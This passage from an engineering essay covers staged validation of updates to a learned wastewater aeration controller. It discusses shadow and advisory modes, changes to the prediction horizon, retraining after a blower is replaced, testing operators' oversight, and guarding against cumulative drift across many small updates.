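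A new sensor can also cause errors, even if it is accurate. Luo and colleagues found that their controller had learned to correct for some miscalibrated sensors. If technicians had replaced those sensors with accurate ones, the same correction would probably have introduced an error.

Some changes need much less than a return to shadow and advisory operation. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) sorts changes to automated data analysis into six kinds by the evidence each requires. A change to logging or report formatting requires only proof that every decision still comes from identical code and inputs. A plant could treat a new operator display the same way, provided the controller doesn't read anything from it.

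Even a new safety rule needs regression tests, because few control actions are safe in every situation. A rule that can only raise the oxygen target protects against high ammonia, but it can send too much oxygen into the unaerated zone. The same paper requires no new evidence for a check that can only veto a statistical finding, because such a check can't add false findings. That exemption doesn't apply to a plant, where a safety rule can cause new problems.

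When several things change at once, the FDA advises manufacturers to assess each change separately and then all of them together. A plant that fits a new probe and also changes the controller's objective should start in shadow mode, since that is the earlier stage, and then move to advisory mode. The FDA also says that a change that only restores a device to its cleared specification is unlikely to need a new submission. Reinstalling the last validated controller is similar, as long as the plant hasn't changed since engineers validated the controller on it.

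### Three updates to the aeration controller

Suppose the basin's engineers refit the controller every month on the latest twelve months of data, with the same equipment and settings. Each refit replaces about a twelfth of the records, and the data still cover every season. The update counts as new data from the same range, so the candidate can go straight from the regression tests to closed-loop probation.

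The length of the data window affects how much testing a refit needs. If the engineers used only the latest three months, the data for the September refit would include no cold weather. The new data would look ordinary, but the controller would have lost its winter examples, so its winter behaviour would need testing as carefully as if the plant had never been through a winter.

Monthly installation also leaves too little time for probation. If probation lasts 30 days and must include two storms, the next candidate will often be ready before the current one has finished. The engineers could refit every month but install a new version only once a quarter. The refits they don't install would still be useful, because a growing difference between their actions and the incumbent's would suggest that the plant is changing.

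Suppose the controller sets its oxygen target by predicting costs over the next four hours, and the engineers extend this prediction horizon to twelve. They might classify the change as a hyperparameter update, since the horizon may be a single number in the software.

But it can reverse a decision. Suppose a lower oxygen target would save $8 of electricity in the first four hours but raise ammonia, which the controller counts as a cost of $3 in those four hours and $9 in the next eight.

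net gain over 4 hours = 8 − 3 = $5

net gain over 12 hours = 8 − 3 − 9 = −$4

The controller with a four-hour horizon lowers the target, while the one with a twelve-hour horizon does not, even if both predict the plant perfectly. This makes the horizon part of the objective, so the candidate should go through advisory mode.

The predictions need new tests too. A year contains 2,190 separate four-hour periods but only 730 twelve-hour ones, so the engineers have a third as many independent cases for checking the longer forecast. In shadow mode, the model can forecast the result of the incumbent's actions and the engineers can compare the forecast with what happens, which would add 28 cases in two weeks.

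In advisory mode, operators would see the candidate's proposals for more air while a heavy load is still hours away. Operators used to the old controller could think the extra air wasteful, so it is better for them to see it first as a proposal. A few weeks of advisory operation that include several heavy loads would probably be enough before closed-loop operation in a narrow band.

The engineers might also avoid changing the model. Luo and colleagues' model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was long enough for most of its actions. Deciding how many chillers to run required looking two hours ahead, because the plant did not allow chillers to switch on and off more often than every two hours. The team kept the model's short horizon and gave that decision to a separate rule. The basin's engineers could similarly keep the four-hour model and add a rule that raises oxygen before a forecast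 storm. The rule would need its own tests, but most of the evidence about ordinary days would still apply.

**Retraining after a blower is replaced.** A new blower can change the effect of the controller's oxygen targets, even though the controller leaves the blowers to the base-layer loop. Suppose the old blower could not slow down enough on quiet nights, so oxygen stayed at 1.3 milligrams per litre even when the controller set a target of 0.8. In the controller's records, a night-time target of 0.8 therefore appears harmless. The new blower can run more slowly, so the base-layer loop now brings oxygen down to 0.8.

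The incumbent controller is unchanged but the plant has been modified, and the controller needs attention before anyone retrains it. The engineers could raise the controller's lower limit at night to 1.3, which would keep the basin in conditions it has already been through. Srivastava's scheme allows this kind of interim operation. Evidence awaiting a retest can support the existing permission until a stated deadline, but it can't support wider authority. The engineers might allow four weeks to retune the base-layer loop and run step tests.

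They can keep many of the old records for retraining. The relation between measured oxygen and ammonia has not changed, so for quiet nights they should train on the oxygen level the basin reached instead of the target. They should drop the old power readings because those came from the old blower.

The candidate then spends about a week in shadow mode, where the engineers check that it handles the new, lower airflow readings sensibly. After that it can enter closed-loop probation by day, but at night operators need to approve any target below 1.3. If nobody is on duty to approve them, the engineers can lower the night limit in steps, for example to 1.1 and then 0.9, and watch ammonia for a week or two at each limit. This takes longer than a refit but much less time than six months of round-the-clock advisory operation.

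### What restaging costs

While a candidate waits, the older version stays in control. If the basin uses $400,000 of electricity a year for aeration and the candidate would save 3 percent, a six-month delay costs $6,000. Many plants would pay that to avoid a permit breach, so a small energy saving is a weak reason to hurry. But if the older version handles the new food factory badly, the delay itself could cause a breach. In that case, the engineers can restrict the older version or switch to a fixed target. They should compare the candidate's risks with those of the version actually running, because the older version's past test results no longer describe its performance.

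Advisory mode also takes up operators' time, which is partly why Google dropped it at its data centres. A controller that makes one decision every fifteen minutes would produce about 17,500 recommendations in six months. The basin's engineers could keep the incumbent in closed-loop control and show operators only the proposals that differ from the incumbent's target by more than 0.1. If one in ten proposals differed by that much, operators would review about ten a day.

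Giving operators more advice does not guarantee that they will scrutinize it more. Srivastava would give human oversight credit only after testing it with deliberate errors at a realistic workload. The plant could mix ten plainly bad proposals into a month of advice and use software to keep any that operators accept from reaching the basin. If operators accepted four of the ten, their approval of the other proposals would be weak evidence that those were good.

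The result probably depends on who is on shift. A sponsored post by itotinsider reports that the average tenure of operators at Hill's Pet Food fell by half as learned quality control spread through the company. Good performance with less experienced staff is a selling point for automation, but a less experienced workforce has fewer people who can recognise bad advice.

Advisory operation can still be worthwhile when a controller's aims have changed. According to the same post, most operators overrode advanced process control when it began to offer live advice in the mid-1980s, and came to trust it only as they saw it perform. Operators may again need time to trust a controller that behaves in an unfamiliar way. Repeating advisory operation for every routine refit would more likely teach them to accept proposals without reading them.

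Shadow mode is cheaper, but even a year of it would not show how the plant responds to the candidate's own actions. If the controller uses its previous target as an input, shadow mode can also misrepresent the candidate, because the engineers have to supply either the target the candidate would have set, which the basin never received, or the one the incumbent set, which the candidate might never have chosen. A week or two is usually enough to find faulty inputs and late outputs. After that, the engineers would learn more from a short closed-loop trial in a narrow band than from another six months of shadow operation.

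### How small updates add up

Suppose the last fully validated version sets an oxygen target of 2.3 in a certain storm. Each refit lowers the target by 0.1, and the engineers accept any new version whose target is within 0.2 of that set by the version it replaces. After eight refits, all of which pass, the target is 1.5, and no reviewer has considered the total change of 0.8.

If each update may move an action by up to *d*, *n* updates can move it by up to *n* × *d*. If the changes went in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the typical total would be closer to √*n* × *d*. For eight updates of 0.2, the total is 1.6 in the worst case and about 0.57 if the directions are random. Updates to a working controller may well keep moving the action in the same direction, because the engineers keep rewarding the same thing, such as lower power use.

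Feng and colleagues simulated this kind of decline, which drug researchers call bio-creep. A developer proposed diagnostic models that were each slightly worse on one measure and better by half as much on another, and the measure that got worse alternated. One policy compared each proposal only with the latest approved version and allowed a loss of up to 0.05. It approved about nine updates over 200 rounds, and average sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715. Specificity, the share of healthy people correctly cleared, fell by a similar amount. When the policy compared every proposal with the first version, sensitivity ended at 0.779.

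Comparing only with the first version failed in a different simulation, where the proposed models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately got worse and better. The first version had a sensitivity of only 0.697, so even a badly deteriorated model could pass. The final sensitivity was 0.749 under this policy and 0.801 under the policy that used the latest version as its reference.

A plant therefore needs to compare each update with the incumbent, to protect recent improvements, and with the last fully validated version, to expose a slow decline. In the storm example, requiring the target to stay within 0.4 of the validated version's would have stopped the fifth refit, which set it 0.5 lower. Under a similar FDA rule for medical software, manufacturers compare each changed device with the most recently cleared one, however many small changes they have made since, and submit it for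 review when the cumulative effect is large enough. Srivastava's scheme does not model the cumulative effect of many small changes, and he advises organisations to set their own limit.

Feng and colleagues' stricter policies compared each candidate with several earlier approved versions. One policy, which used every approved version, ended at about 0.78 in the first simulation and 0.80 in the second. For a plant, this would mostly take computer time, since the engineers could run all the stored versions through the same scenarios on the current simulator.

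These safeguards weaken when conditions change. In another of the simulations, each proposed model was worse than the current one on average but better at certain points in a repeating cycle. The policy that compared candidates with every approved version still approved some of them, and average sensitivity over the run was 0.687, compared with 0.712 for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up, confirms that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data distribution stays the same. Conditions in a basin change with the seasons, so a candidate that outperforms the current controller in July could do worse than it in January. The comparison with the validated version should therefore always include winter scenarios.

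Feng and colleagues suggest combining automatic approvals with a comprehensive expert review every couple of years. The basin's engineers could do something similar by fully revalidating the controller once a year, or sooner if a candidate differs from the validated version by more than the limit. The revalidation would include the simulated scenarios, a hazard review, and a period in advisory mode for any situation in which the controller now acts very differently. The version that passes becomes the reference against which the next year's refits are measured.
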